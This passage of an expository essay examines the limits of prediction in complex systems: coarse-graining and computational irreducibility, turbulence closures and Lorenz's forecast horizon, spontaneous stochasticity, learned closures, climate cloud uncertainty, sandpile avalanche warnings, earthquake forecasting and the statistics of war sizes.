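His other premise is that no real prediction meets such standards. Scientific forecasts are always limited in precision, range and certainty, and forecasters score them by degree. So a proof that a process is irreducible does not show that it is unpredictable in the sense that matters to science.

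Tabatabaei Ghomi directs this argument at the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who used irreducibility to explain emergence. For Bedau, a large-scale phenomenon is emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that if prediction has to be perfect, everything in nature counts as emergent, and if it doesn't, irreducibility no longer guarantees anything. Huneman's account adds that emergent phenomena become predictable at a coarser level, for example through coarse-graining. Tabatabaei Ghomi finds this more promising but sees no objective way to say how much coarse-graining is allowed.

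Tabatabaei Ghomi's central argument seems right, and Wolfram's early work is consistent with it. He quotes Wolfram saying in 1984 that one could bound the long-run entropy of complex automata, even though no finite procedure could compute it to arbitrary precision. But Tabatabaei Ghomi also claims that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears under coarse-graining, citing the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0. That example is too weak to support the claim, because the 63-color version of rule 110, with blocks of six, is also a coarse-graining and is as irreducible as the original.

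His argument also shows only that irreducibility does not imply unpredictability. It gives no reason to expect that a particular coarse question has an easy answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly up to the observer, but that the system determines which projections are valid. In the automaton that combines rules 110 and 128, an observer can forecast the digits a million steps ahead with simple arithmetic, but has to run rule 110 to forecast the letters.

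## Fluids and weather: when unresolved detail changes the large scale

A weather model coarse-grains the atmosphere by dividing it into cells, typically ten to a hundred kilometres wide, and storing one average wind, temperature and humidity for each. Turbulent air has eddies down to about a millimetre, so an enormous number of different flows share the same averages. Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse rules for cellular automata, but cell averages in a turbulent fluid follow no such rules, because eddies smaller than a cell keep affecting the averages.

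The trouble comes from one feature of the fluid equations. A flow carries its own momentum along, so the equations contain products of velocities. Let u be the velocity in one direction and let ⟨ ⟩ stand for averaging over a cell. Then

⟨u²⟩ = ⟨u⟩² + ⟨(u − ⟨u⟩)²⟩.

Suppose half the air in a cell moves at 8 metres per second and half at 12. The average velocity is 10 and its square is 100, but the average of the squares is 104. If all the air in the cell moves at 10, both numbers are 100. A forecaster who stores only averages cannot tell the two cells apart, yet they carry different amounts of momentum into their neighbours. The extra 4 is the *subgrid stress*, and the *closure problem* is to estimate it from the averages alone.

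Writing an equation for the stress doesn't help, because that equation contains averages of products of three velocities, the equation for those contains averages of products of four, and so on. Boltzmann avoided a similar chain of equations by assuming that colliding molecules are independent, but neighbouring eddies are not. As in Mori and Zwanzig's equations, the dropped eddies add noise to the averages and make them depend on their own past values, and in turbulence this dependence fades slowly.

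### Eddy viscosity

The simplest closure treats small eddies as extra friction. Large eddies lose energy to smaller ones on average, much as a stirred fluid loses energy to the random motion of its molecules. In 1963 the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed an *eddy viscosity* of (CΔ)²|S|, where Δ is the cell width, |S| measures how strongly the resolved flow shears, and C is a constant between about 0.1 and 0.2. For cells 100 metres wide, a shear of 0.01 per second and C = 0.17, the eddy viscosity is 2.9 square metres per second, about 200,000 times the molecular viscosity of air.

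The formula uses only resolved quantities, so it turns the averages into a closed law. Its accuracy depends on the quantity being predicted. *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Bonev and colleagues, 2026) compares coarse simulations of a two-dimensional turbulent flow with a fully resolved one, at a Reynolds number (speed times size divided by viscosity) of 16,000. Smagorinsky's formula cut the average error in the energy at each length scale from 140 percent to 33 percent. But it raised the error in the typical velocity from 16 to 30 percent and in the variance of the local rotation from 16 to 55 percent.

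Some aggregate properties of a turbulent flow can be estimated with very little detail. In 1935 the British physicist G. I. Taylor argued that the rate at which turbulence turns motion into heat, per kilogram of fluid, is about U³/L, where U is the typical velocity fluctuation and L is the size of the largest eddies. Viscosity produces the heat but does not appear in the formula, because the large eddies set the rate at which energy passes down to smaller ones. Viscosity only determines how small the eddies get before they dissipate.

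Other small details, such as the roughness of a pipe's wall, can still affect the large-scale flow. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) discusses experiments from the early 1930s in which Johann Nikuradse glued sand grains of uniform size to the inside of pipes. At high Reynolds numbers the friction no longer depended on viscosity, as Taylor's argument suggests, but it rose with the cube root of the grain size. Doubling the grain size therefore raises the friction by about a quarter, even when the grains are tiny compared with the pipe.

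### Lorenz's 1969 argument

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, best known for a 1963 paper on chaos in a system of three equations, made a stronger claim in 1969 about fluids with many scales of motion. He proposed that two states that differ by a small error become as different as two randomly chosen states after a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

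The argument starts from how fast eddies of different sizes turn over. In Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, the velocity of an eddy of size ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(1/3). Its turnover time is its size divided by its velocity, so it is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). An eddy one eighth as large turns over in a quarter of the time.

Suppose a forecast has every eddy right except the smallest ones. After roughly one of their turnover times, those eddies have disturbed the eddies twice their size, which then disturb the next size up. If T is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the error reaches them and makes them wrong after at most

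T × (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + 2^(−6/3) + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T.

Each term is 63 percent of the one before, so the sum stays finite however many terms we add. Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter times to the sum. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, errors of any size double at the same rate, so each halving of the initial error adds another full doubling time.

| First error, as a fraction of the largest scale | Horizon in turbulence, in turnover times of the largest eddy | Horizon in ordinary chaos, in doubling times |
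|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.63 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 2.53 | 5 |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69 | 10 |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 2.70 | 20 |

The figure of 2.7 is only approximate, because it assumes that errors spread to eddies twice as large at each step. If each step tripled the eddy size, the figure would be 1.9. In *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) restate this version of the argument, credit it to Douglas Lilly, and get about one turnover time by a slightly different route. The important result is that the horizon is finite and comparable to the largest turnover time. Direct simulations of turbulence have since confirmed that errors spread from small eddies to large ones.

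The result also depends on the 2/3 power. If eddies of all sizes had the same turnover time, every term in the series would be 1, and better data would always extend the forecast. Atmospheric winds roughly follow Kolmogorov's law at scales up to a few hundred kilometres, but at larger scales the turnover time changes much less with size. Better measurements of large weather systems can therefore extend a forecast until the remaining error lies mostly in the smaller eddies. With the constants he chose, Lorenz estimated a horizon of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

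Errors in turbulent air grow as in ordinary chaos only while they are smaller than the velocity of the smallest eddies. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, the Reynolds number is about 10⁹, and the smallest eddies move at about 6 centimetres per second. An error below that speed grows by a factor of e roughly every three milliseconds. To extend the forecast by one turnover time of the largest eddies, here 100 seconds, a forecaster would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of about 10 to the power 13,700. The random motion of molecules prevents a reduction anywhere near that large.

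### Spontaneous stochasticity

Lorenz's claim raises the question of what happens if both the initial error and the viscosity shrink towards zero. If the solutions stay random in that limit, physicists speak of *spontaneous stochasticity*. They found it first in the paths of particles that a turbulent flow carries along. Two particles a distance r apart separate at a speed proportional to r^(1/3), which in suitable units gives

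dr/dt = r^(1/3).

If the gap between two particles in the turbulent flow starts at 0.001, it reaches 1 at time 1.485. If it starts at a millionth, it reaches 1 at time 1.4999, and if it starts at exactly zero, it can reach 1 at time 1.5. In a smooth chaotic flow with dr/dt = r, the first two gaps take 6.9 and 13.8 to reach 1, and a gap of zero stays zero forever. The turbulent equation also allows a gap of zero to stay zero, so it does not determine what two particles at the same point will do. Even the slightest noise separates them, and the time they take to move far apart hardly depends on the strength of the noise.

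The same might happen to the whole velocity field. As the viscosity goes to zero, the Navier–Stokes equations become the Euler equations, and mathematicians have proved that these can have many solutions from one starting state. Noise would randomly determine which solution occurs, and the outcome would remain random as the noise vanished. But if the noise vanishes much faster than the viscosity, the outcome is deterministic.

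Simulating a real fluid with molecular noise at a high Reynolds number is beyond existing computers, so the evidence comes from simplified models. A *shell model* ignores position in space and keeps one complex number for each band of eddy sizes. Each band is half the size of the one before, and neighbouring bands exchange energy. Valadão and colleagues ran such a model at two viscosities, with 23 and 28 bands. They started pairs of runs from the same state but gave them different random noise, at the level that thermal motion would produce. The difference between the runs grew exponentially at first. Once it exceeded the velocity of the smallest eddies, its growth rate fell as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the difference, and the curves for the two viscosities coincided. With this kind of growth, the difference reaches any given size in a finite time that barely depends on its initial size,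 as Lorenz had proposed.

They also simulated the flap of a butterfly's wings as a disturbance confined to scales so small that viscosity dominates. Over a thousand runs, the typical disturbance shrank by several orders of magnitude before it grew. With thermal noise in the model, it shrank to about the size of the noise and then grew as the noise alone would have. Even a flap this small can therefore change the weather in principle, but the thermal motion of air molecules would have changed it anyway.

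A *logarithmic lattice* is closer to a real fluid. It keeps the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, with their symmetries and conserved quantities, but includes only wavelengths spaced by a constant factor. Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev (2025), in *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice*, set this factor to the golden ratio, 1.618. They measured how one large-scale component of the flow's rotation varied across many runs that differed only in their noise.

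With a rough starting flow, all the runs agreed when the noise was reduced at a fixed Reynolds number, but not when the Reynolds number was raised, even though raising it also weakened the noise. Instead, the results settled into a distribution of definite width, which was the same for noise settings of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. With a smooth starting flow, the rotation in the frictionless equations became infinite at time 0.1125. Ortiz and colleagues compared runs at Reynolds numbers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At time 0.075, before the rotation became infinite, the runs converged on a single value. At time 0.2, after it had, they converged on a spread of values, even though the weakest noise had an amplitude of only 10⁻¹³.

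The distribution appears to be predictable even though individual runs are not. Ortiz and colleagues conjecture that the limit exists, is random, consists of solutions of the Euler equations, and does not depend on the details of the noise. They report numerical support for all four claims, but the evidence for the last claim is thin because they tried only two ways of weakening the noise as the Reynolds number rose.

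Most of this is unproved for real flows. Eyink and Goldenfeld list rigorous proofs for several toy models. For ordinary fluid equations, simulations show spontaneous stochasticity in two unstable flows: streams sliding past each other across a sharp boundary, and a heavy fluid lying on a lighter one. Mathematicians have proved that the frictionless equations have multiple solutions in both cases, which is necessary but not sufficient for spontaneous stochasticity. For three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow with thermal noise, even the right interpretation is "poorly understood", according to *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025), and simplified models suggest a wider range of outcomes is possible.

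The laboratory evidence for spontaneously random particle paths is indirect. Turbulence mixes a dye at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the dye's molecules diffuse, and a theorem shows that, away from walls, only such paths can produce this. Tracking particles directly has been inconclusive, because it is hard to follow enough particles that start close together for long enough.

### Learned closures

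Researchers now often train neural networks on detailed simulations to supply the closure term. Wang and colleagues proved a limit on this approach in a theorem first circulated in 2024. In general, the coarse state does not determine the correct term, so a closure that uses only the coarse state has a minimum error that a larger network cannot reduce. They also proved that including the coarse state's history does not remove the ambiguity, and they conclude that adding randomness does not solve the problem.

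They identified the best possible closure for long-run statistics, which is the average of the correct term over all the detailed states that share a coarse state, weighted by how often the flow visits them. This closure is slightly wrong in every individual case, but it gets the flow of probability between coarse states right on average. However, it is hard to learn. If d is the dimension of the set of states that the flow visits in the long run, the error of a closure trained on N detailed snapshots shrinks no faster than N^(−1/(d+2)). With d = 10, halving that bound takes 4,096 times as much data, while halving the error of statistics averaged directly from the snapshots takes only four times as much. They argue that anyone with enough data to train the closure could compute the statistics directly from that data.

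Their experiments used 384 snapshots from a single detailed simulation, while earlier work used tens or hundreds of thousands. The table gives errors for the flow with a Reynolds number of 16,000.

| Method | Energy at each scale | Typical velocity | Variance of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse simulation, no closure | 140% | 16% | 16% |
| Eddy viscosity that adjusts to the flow | 17% | 12% | 34% |
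| Learned closure, present state only | 186% | 20% | 12% |
| Learned closure with memory | 73% | 9% | 5% |
| Learned random closure | 91% | 9% | 9% |
| Neural operator | 14% | 0.3% | 19% |

The last row is their own alternative, a network that replaces the fluid solver altogether. They trained it first on coarse simulations that take little computation, and then on the few detailed snapshots and the fluid equations. It simulated 100 units of time in 1.6 seconds, compared with 526 seconds for the detailed simulation. It did best on energy and velocity but not on the variance of rotation. An adjusted version of Smagorinsky's formula came close to it on energy without any training data.

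Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, reached a more favourable conclusion about randomness. He argued that the usual method of training a closure, minimizing the squared distance between forecast and outcome, goes wrong when the outcome is uncertain. If the true outcome is +1 or −1 with equal chance, a forecast of 0 has an average squared error of 1. A forecast that picks +1 or −1 at random has the right distribution, but its average squared error is 2. Training on squared error therefore favours the forecast of 0, even though 0 never occurs. Brolly proved that, far enough ahead in a chaotic system, such training pushes a closure towards forecasts with no variability.

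He used the *energy score* instead, which is the average distance between forecast and outcome minus half the average distance between two independent forecasts. Lower scores are better. In the example, the constant forecast scores 1, and the random forecast, which has the correct distribution, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Brolly tested this on a two-layer model of large-scale ocean and atmospheric flow. He trained the same type of neural network with and without a random input, using 100 simulated years of coarse-grained data, and tested it on another 100 years. He also varied the length of the stretch of simulation over which he scored the closure during training, from a single two-hour step to several weeks. The error in the energy spectrum, defined as the mean squared logarithm of the ratio between simulated and true energy, was

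- 0.229 for the coarse model without a closure,
- 0.056 for the best deterministic closure, which he trained on stretches of about 24 days,
- 0.0037 for the best random closure.

If these are natural logarithms, the typical error in energy at a given scale fell from about 60 percent to 27 percent and then to 6 percent. The deterministic closure lost energy at scales below about 25 kilometres, which made the flow too smooth. Several machine-learning weather models have had the same fault. The random closure also gave better forecasts at every lead time from 1 to 30 days. However, random closures trained on stretches shorter than two days still became unstable before the end of the 100-year run, as did deterministic ones trained on stretches shorter than four days.

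The two papers disagree about whether a closure should be random. Wang and colleagues point out that the best closure for long-run statistics is a conditional average, which involves no randomness. Brolly's theorem concerns what training on squared error over long stretches produces, so a good deterministic closure could exist and still be hard to find this way. In a forecast from a particular starting state, the unresolved eddies make the outcome uncertain, so a closure that cannot represent a spread of outcomes is at a disadvantage. The papers also used vastly different amounts of data, which probably explains much of the gap between their experimental results. Neither paper tests its closures on a full climate model.

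### Weather paths and climate averages

As expected, Brolly's 100-year runs stop matching the reference simulation day by day after the first few weeks. Their energy spectrum is still nearly right because it is a long-run average, which depends on the rule that evolves the flow rather than on the starting state. Weather and climate differ in the same way. A forecaster in Paris cannot say whether it will rain on 14 July next year, but can say with great confidence that July will be warmer than January.

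Averaging removes errors in the starting state but not errors in the closure, the formula that approximates the effects of unresolved processes. Every cell uses the same closure at every step, so its bias does not cancel. Simulating a century over a million cells gives a very precise estimate of the climate, but the estimate is still biased.

Unresolved detail matters most in clouds. Low clouds depend on eddies tens or hundreds of metres across, far smaller than the cells of a global climate model. Wang and colleagues note that a fully resolved simulation of even a small region of the atmosphere takes months. Clouds have a net cooling effect on the Earth of about 20 watts per square metre, because they reflect more energy as sunlight than they trap as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre of heating, so a change of one fifth in the clouds' net effect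 would be about as large as the direct effect of the doubling.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its 2021 assessment, estimated that clouds amplify warming by 0.42 watts per square metre per degree of warming, with a very likely range from −0.10 to 0.94. All other responses together oppose warming by about 1.58 in the same units. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is then about 3.9/(1.58 − c) degrees, where c is the effect of clouds. The central estimate of c gives 3.4 degrees, the low end 2.3 and the high end 6.1. Evidence from past climates and from the warming observed so far narrows the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, but clouds remain the largest source of uncertainty. All of these values imply warming, so the uncertainty about unresolved clouds affects only its size.

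More data on present-day clouds will only partly settle the matter. The ideal closure in Wang and colleagues' theorem depends on how often each detailed state occurs, and those frequencies change with the climate. So a closure that reproduces today's clouds perfectly could still give the wrong clouds for a world three degrees warmer.

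## Sandpiles, earthquakes and wars: predicting rare large events

A climate average is reliable partly because no single day contributes much to it. Other totals depend mostly on a few events. A handful of great earthquakes release most seismic energy, and the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states since the 1820s. Forecasting such totals also requires knowing something about the largest events.

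### The Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld sandpile

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model pile of sand on a square grid. A cell that holds four or more grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid leave the pile. We add one grain at a time and wait for the toppling to stop before adding the next. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one added grain causes.

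Suppose every cell of a 3 × 3 grid holds three grains and we add one to the centre.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Topplings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain added | 3 3 3 | 3 4 3 | 3 3 3 | 0 |
| Centre topples | 3 4 3 | 4 0 4 | 3 4 3 | 1 |
| Four side cells topple | 5 0 5 | 0 4 0 | 5 0 5 | 5 |
| Centre topples again | 5 1 5 | 1 0 1 | 5 1 5 | 6 |
| Four corners topple | 1 3 1 | 3 0 3 | 1 3 1 | 10 |

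One grain causes ten topplings, and 12 of the 28 grains leave the pile. Formenti and Perrot (2019) explain in *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* that, in this model, every order of toppling leads to the same final pile, with the same number of topplings at each cell.

The number of grains in the pile does not determine the size of the next avalanche. If we remove one grain from a corner of the full grid before adding one to the centre, the avalanche still has ten topplings. If we remove it from the centre instead, nothing topples. Both piles hold 26 grains before the addition, so this is another closure failure.

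If we add grains at random places on an empty grid, the first avalanches are small and the pile fills up. Once it is heavily loaded, avalanches often reach the edge and carry grains out. The pile settles into a critical state where gains and losses balance, and one grain can set off an avalanche of any size up to the whole grid. Slow loading is enough to bring the pile to this state, a tendency called *self-organized criticality*. A magnet, by contrast, reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature precisely.

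The rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows the state of every cell and where the next grain will land can compute the next avalanche in advance. Formenti and Perrot review how much faster a prediction can be than simulating the avalanche. In a one-dimensional pile, many processors working in parallel can quickly compute whether a given cell will topple. In three or more dimensions they cannot, if the conjecture that rules out shortcuts for lattice gases is true. The question was still open for the original two-dimensional pile in 2019. Someone forecasting a real pile usually has the more basic problem of not knowing where all the grains are or where the next one will fall.

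### Averages that never settle

In piles like this, the sizes of avalanches often follow a *power law*: the density of events of size s is proportional to s raised to a fixed negative power. With an exponent of −1.6, events between 100 and 1,000 are about a quarter as common as events between 10 and 100, but ten times as large. Each tenfold range of sizes then contributes about 2.5 times as much to the total size of all events as the range below it. A distribution whose large events contribute this much to the total has a *heavy tail*.

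If sizes run from 1 up to a cutoff S, a formula in Ramos (2011), *Scale Invariant Avalanches*, gives the mean for this exponent as

1.5 × (S^0.4 − 1) / (1 − S^(−0.6)).

The mean is 23 if the cutoff is a thousand, 375 if it is a million and about 6,000 if it is a billion. Without a cutoff there is no finite mean.

We can still average any finite record of events, but the result depends mostly on the largest one. The chance that an event exceeds s is s^(−0.6), so the largest of N events typically has a size M for which N × M^(−0.6) is about 1, which means N is about M^0.6. By the formula, the other events average about 1.5 M^0.4, and there are about M^0.6 of them, so they add up to about 1.5 M. The total is thus around 2.5 times the largest event, however many events the record has. The average is typically about 250 for a thousand events and about 25,000 for a million. The 1/√N rule does not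 help, because it requires a finite standard deviation.

The number of large events is much easier to predict than the total size of all events. Each event either exceeds 100 or doesn't, so the count obeys the 1/√N rule. About 6.3 percent of events exceed 100, so a thousand events include 63 of them, give or take 8, and a million include 63,100, give or take about 240. If the process doesn't change, a forecaster can therefore learn the distribution of sizes and the long-run rate of large events. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict when the next large event will come.

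Some quantities depend on a single part of a system even when no distribution involved has a heavy tail. An iron wire's stiffness averages over its whole length, but its strength depends on its worst defect. Sarkar, Biswas and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, recount that Leonardo da Vinci found around 1500 that shorter wires carry more weight. In a standard model, strength falls as the volume raised to the power −1/m, where m depends on the material. If m is 10, a wire of the same thickness but a thousand times as long is about half as strong.

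### Warning signs in piles

Many physicists concluded from the sandpile model that large events give no warning, because any small avalanche might grow into a large one. Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy (2008), in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems*, tested this on a real pile. They dropped four-millimetre steel beads one at a time between two vertical glass plates, forming a pile one bead thick. After each drop they waited a few seconds, photographed the pile and counted the beads that had moved since the last photograph. They made more than 55,000 drops over 310 hours. The pile held about 3,300 beads, and the avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of −1.6.

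An avalanche counted as large if it moved more than 100 beads, which happened once every 26 drops on average. The sizes of earlier avalanches barely helped predict the next large one. The waiting times between large avalanches looked like those of random events. Somewhat larger avalanches than usual clustered around the large ones, but the effect was too weak to use for prediction.

The arrangement of the beads contained more information. Ramos and colleagues divided each picture into cells, each made up of the points closer to one bead than to any other. They calculated C²/4πS for each cell, where C is its perimeter and S its area. This number is 1.103 for a regular hexagon, the cell shape in the most orderly packing, and 1.273 for a square. Its average over the pile began to rise about 50 drops before a large avalanche and kept rising until the avalanche.

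They then turned an alarm on whenever the average was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. The alarm was on 51 percent of the time and caught 62 percent of the large avalanches and 64 percent of avalanches of more than 316 beads. When they also turned it on for twelve drops after each large avalanche, and kept it on half the time overall, it caught 65 percent of the large ones.

An alarm that was on at random 51 percent of the time would catch 51 percent of large avalanches, so the gain is small. The chance that the next drop causes a large avalanche is 3.8 percent on average, about 4.7 percent with the alarm on and 3.0 percent with it off. The gain is probably not due to chance, because when Ramos and colleagues split the data into ten stretches of 5,000 drops, the success rate varied by only about four percentage points between them. But they seem to have chosen the 50-drop window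 using the same data, so the success rate might be slightly lower on a new pile.

A warning sign found in 3,300 beads may not hold in a much larger system. In *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, Shah (2025) studied this in a model where grains enter at the top row and fall out at the bottom. A site with two grains passes one to each of the two sites diagonally below it. No site topples more than once in an avalanche, which makes exact calculation possible.

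Shah's first alarm uses waiting times. A large avalanche empties the region it passes through, so the alarm is switched off for a while after each one and then stays on until the next. For avalanches anywhere in a wide pile, it beats chance by only about one percentage point, because unrelated avalanches elsewhere hide the effect. But it clearly beats chance when it covers only a strip about as wide as a large avalanche. Its results were the same for piles of 144, 256 and 400 rows, and Shah concludes that some skill remains in an infinitely large pile. The skill comes mostly from the low chance of a large avalanche soon after another in the same place, and it is weaker for the very largest avalanches.

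The second alarm is on when the pile holds more grains than a set threshold, and its advantage over chance shrinks as L^(−1/4), where L is the number of rows. For avalanches that run at least 80 percent of the way down a pile 2√L sites wide, with the alarm on half the time, Shah's formula gives a success rate of about 64 percent for 100 rows and 51 percent for a million rows. The total gives little warning in a large pile because the density of grains fluctuates by only about L^(−3/4), in line with the 1/√N rule, while it takes an excess of about L^(−1/2) to change the avalanches noticeably.

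Density is a much better predictor in the Manna sandpile, where a site with two or more grains sends two of them to randomly chosen neighbours and can topple many times in one avalanche. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, simulated this model on grids of up to 128 by 128 sites. On the largest grid, they called an avalanche extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, which happened about once per 380,000 added grains.

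Besides the density of grains, they calculated how unevenly the load is divided between the middle of the grid and the strips near its edges. The middle is usually heavier, and even more so before an extreme avalanche. The scores below give the chance that a pile about to have an extreme avalanche ranks above a randomly chosen quiet pile, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Side of grid | Density alone | Density and contrast | Contrast alone, among piles with equal numbers of grains |
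|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.974 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The last column shows that the number of grains does not fully describe how ready the pile is for a large avalanche. Orzechowski and colleagues hypothesize that an avalanche in an overloaded middle has farther to travel before it loses grains at the edge. On the largest grid, the two numbers predicted avalanches as well as a neural network that was given every site, though a better network might outperform both.

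These scores are good, but they don't mean the alarm can predict the next event. On the largest grid, the fraction of extreme avalanches the alarm missed and the fraction of quiet states in which it sounded added up to 0.059. If the two fractions are equal, the alarm is on about 3 percent of the time and catches about 97 percent of extreme avalanches. A grain added during an alarm still has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing an extreme avalanche.

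It is also unclear whether the result carries over to other piles. Orzechowski and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes. According to Shah, earlier work found that predictions from density become nearly perfect in very large Manna piles, but only for avalanches too rare for the predictions to be useful. The same line of research found that predictions had little skill in the original sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld.

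### Earthquakes

With each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer and about 32 times more energetic, so all the earthquakes at one magnitude together release roughly three times as much energy as those one step below. Ramos converts this pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter law, into a power law for energy with an exponent of −5/3, close to the exponent for the bead pile. The law cannot hold for arbitrarily large earthquakes because faults are finite, and a version that tapers off at high magnitudes describes the largest earthquakes better.

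In 1999 the journal *Nature* held a seven-week debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. According to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026), some contributors pointed to decades of failed searches for repeatable warning signs, while others thought it too early to give up because observations were limited and how a rupture starts was poorly understood. Ramos and colleagues noted that many researchers considered earthquakes inherently unpredictable if they are an instance of self-organized criticality. The bead pile weakens that inference, although researchers cannot photograph the inside of a fault as they can the pile.

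The debate shifted attention from yes-or-no prediction to the question of how predictable earthquakes are. The standard forecasting model, called ETAS, gives the rate of earthquakes at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) g(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude mᵢ at time tᵢ raises the rate by an amount that grows exponentially with its magnitude above a threshold m₀. This increase fades over time according to the function g. If each earthquake triggers 0.8 others on average, four out of five earthquakes are aftershocks, in the sense that an earlier earthquake triggered them.

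Zhuang and Sornette measure predictability by comparing the true process with one that has the same average rate but no pattern. Suppose the earthquake rate in a region is half its average for 95 percent of the time and 10.5 times its average for the other 5 percent. About half of the earthquakes fall in the active 5 percent. Someone who knows the current rate assigns the earthquakes that occur, on a geometric average, about 2.5 times the probability that a constant-rate forecast would.

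Zhuang and Sornette conclude that nearly all the predictability researchers have established comes from earthquakes clustering in time and concentrating along known faults. Magnitude is much harder to predict. In the ETAS model, the size of each new earthquake is drawn from the Gutenberg–Richter law, independently of earlier earthquakes. Some studies find that past magnitudes do affect later ones, but others find that the effect disappears once they allow for the small aftershocks that instruments miss just after a large earthquake. Zhuang and Sornette themselves disagree about whether one of the studies that found an effect was careful enough.

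Other proposed regularities have done no better. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had come roughly every 22 years on the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, and in 1985 seismologists predicted the next one by 1993, but it came in 2004. Large earthquakes often have foreshocks, but an earthquake counts as a foreshock only if a larger one follows, and few small earthquakes lead to a large one. Zhuang and Sornette also discuss the proposal that some great earthquakes are outliers with their own mechanism, which might make them more predictable. Although Sornette helped develop this idea, they call the evidence suggestive and say that it still needs tests on future earthquakes.

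A forecast of this kind can be skilful and still leave any particular earthquake uncertain. If a moderate shock raises the chance of a large one in the next week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the risk is a hundred times higher, but about 99 of every 100 such warnings will not be followed by a large earthquake.

### The sizes of wars

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, also collected records of deadly conflicts since about 1820. He found that the number of conflicts fell regularly as their size increased, from small clashes to world wars, and that their outbreaks were spread over the years much like random events.

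Aaron Clauset, an American computer scientist, repeated the analysis with modern methods in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The larger half, with more than about 7,000 battle deaths each, fitted a power law with an exponent of −1.53 (standard error 0.07). An exponent above −2 means that the average size of a war is infinite unless something limits how large wars can get. The outbreaks were again consistent with wars starting at random, at a constant average rate of about one every two years.

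No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the world wars, and some scholars see this as a trend towards peace. Clauset's model quite often produces quiet periods this long by chance. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant. In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), however, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest and found that the distribution probably shifted towards smaller wars around 1950. With so few large wars, whether a trend appears can depend on the method, and I don't think the record settles the question.

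The power law is also uncertain. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman warned that a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales is weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions look almost the same over a limited range. They examined 24 data sets that people had described as power laws and found the case truly convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in English.

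Small errors in the fit matter most for the largest events. If Clauset's exponent holds far beyond the data, the chance of a war with more than 100 million battle deaths is roughly 15 percent per century. Changing the exponent by one standard error gives about 8 or 28 percent, depending on the direction. The calculation also assumes that nuclear weapons and alliances have not changed the pattern.

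A particular war may be predictable even if the dates of past outbreaks look random. The large avalanches in the bead pile also came at random intervals, but the arrangement of the beads gave some warning. An analyst who follows two hostile governments likewise has information that a list of past wars leaves out.

### Setting off small avalanches on purpose

Ski resorts use explosives to bring down snow before a dangerous amount builds up. Cajueiro and Andrade (2013), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, simulated a similar policy in a directed sandpile. Their controller protected one square region of the grid. Whenever a new grain was likely to land there, the controller used a copy of the region to test the effect of dropping a grain on each site. If a grain dropped on a site would start an avalanche of four or more topplings, the controller emptied that site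 by pushing its one grain to a site below.

Large avalanches in the region became much rarer, even counting those the controller set off. The controller intervened about once every three time steps. When it ignored avalanches smaller than eight topplings, it intervened about once every eight steps and prevented fewer large ones. The controller also worked in a preliminary run on the original sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld.

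The controller did not have to forecast when or where the next large avalanche would start, but it needed the present state of every site in the region and the exact toppling rule, so it still relied heavily on conditional prediction. When Cajueiro and Andrade had it empty loaded sites blindly instead, the number of large avalanches fell only slightly. Steering can therefore succeed without a forecast of the next event, but the result does not show that it can succeed without knowledge of the details.

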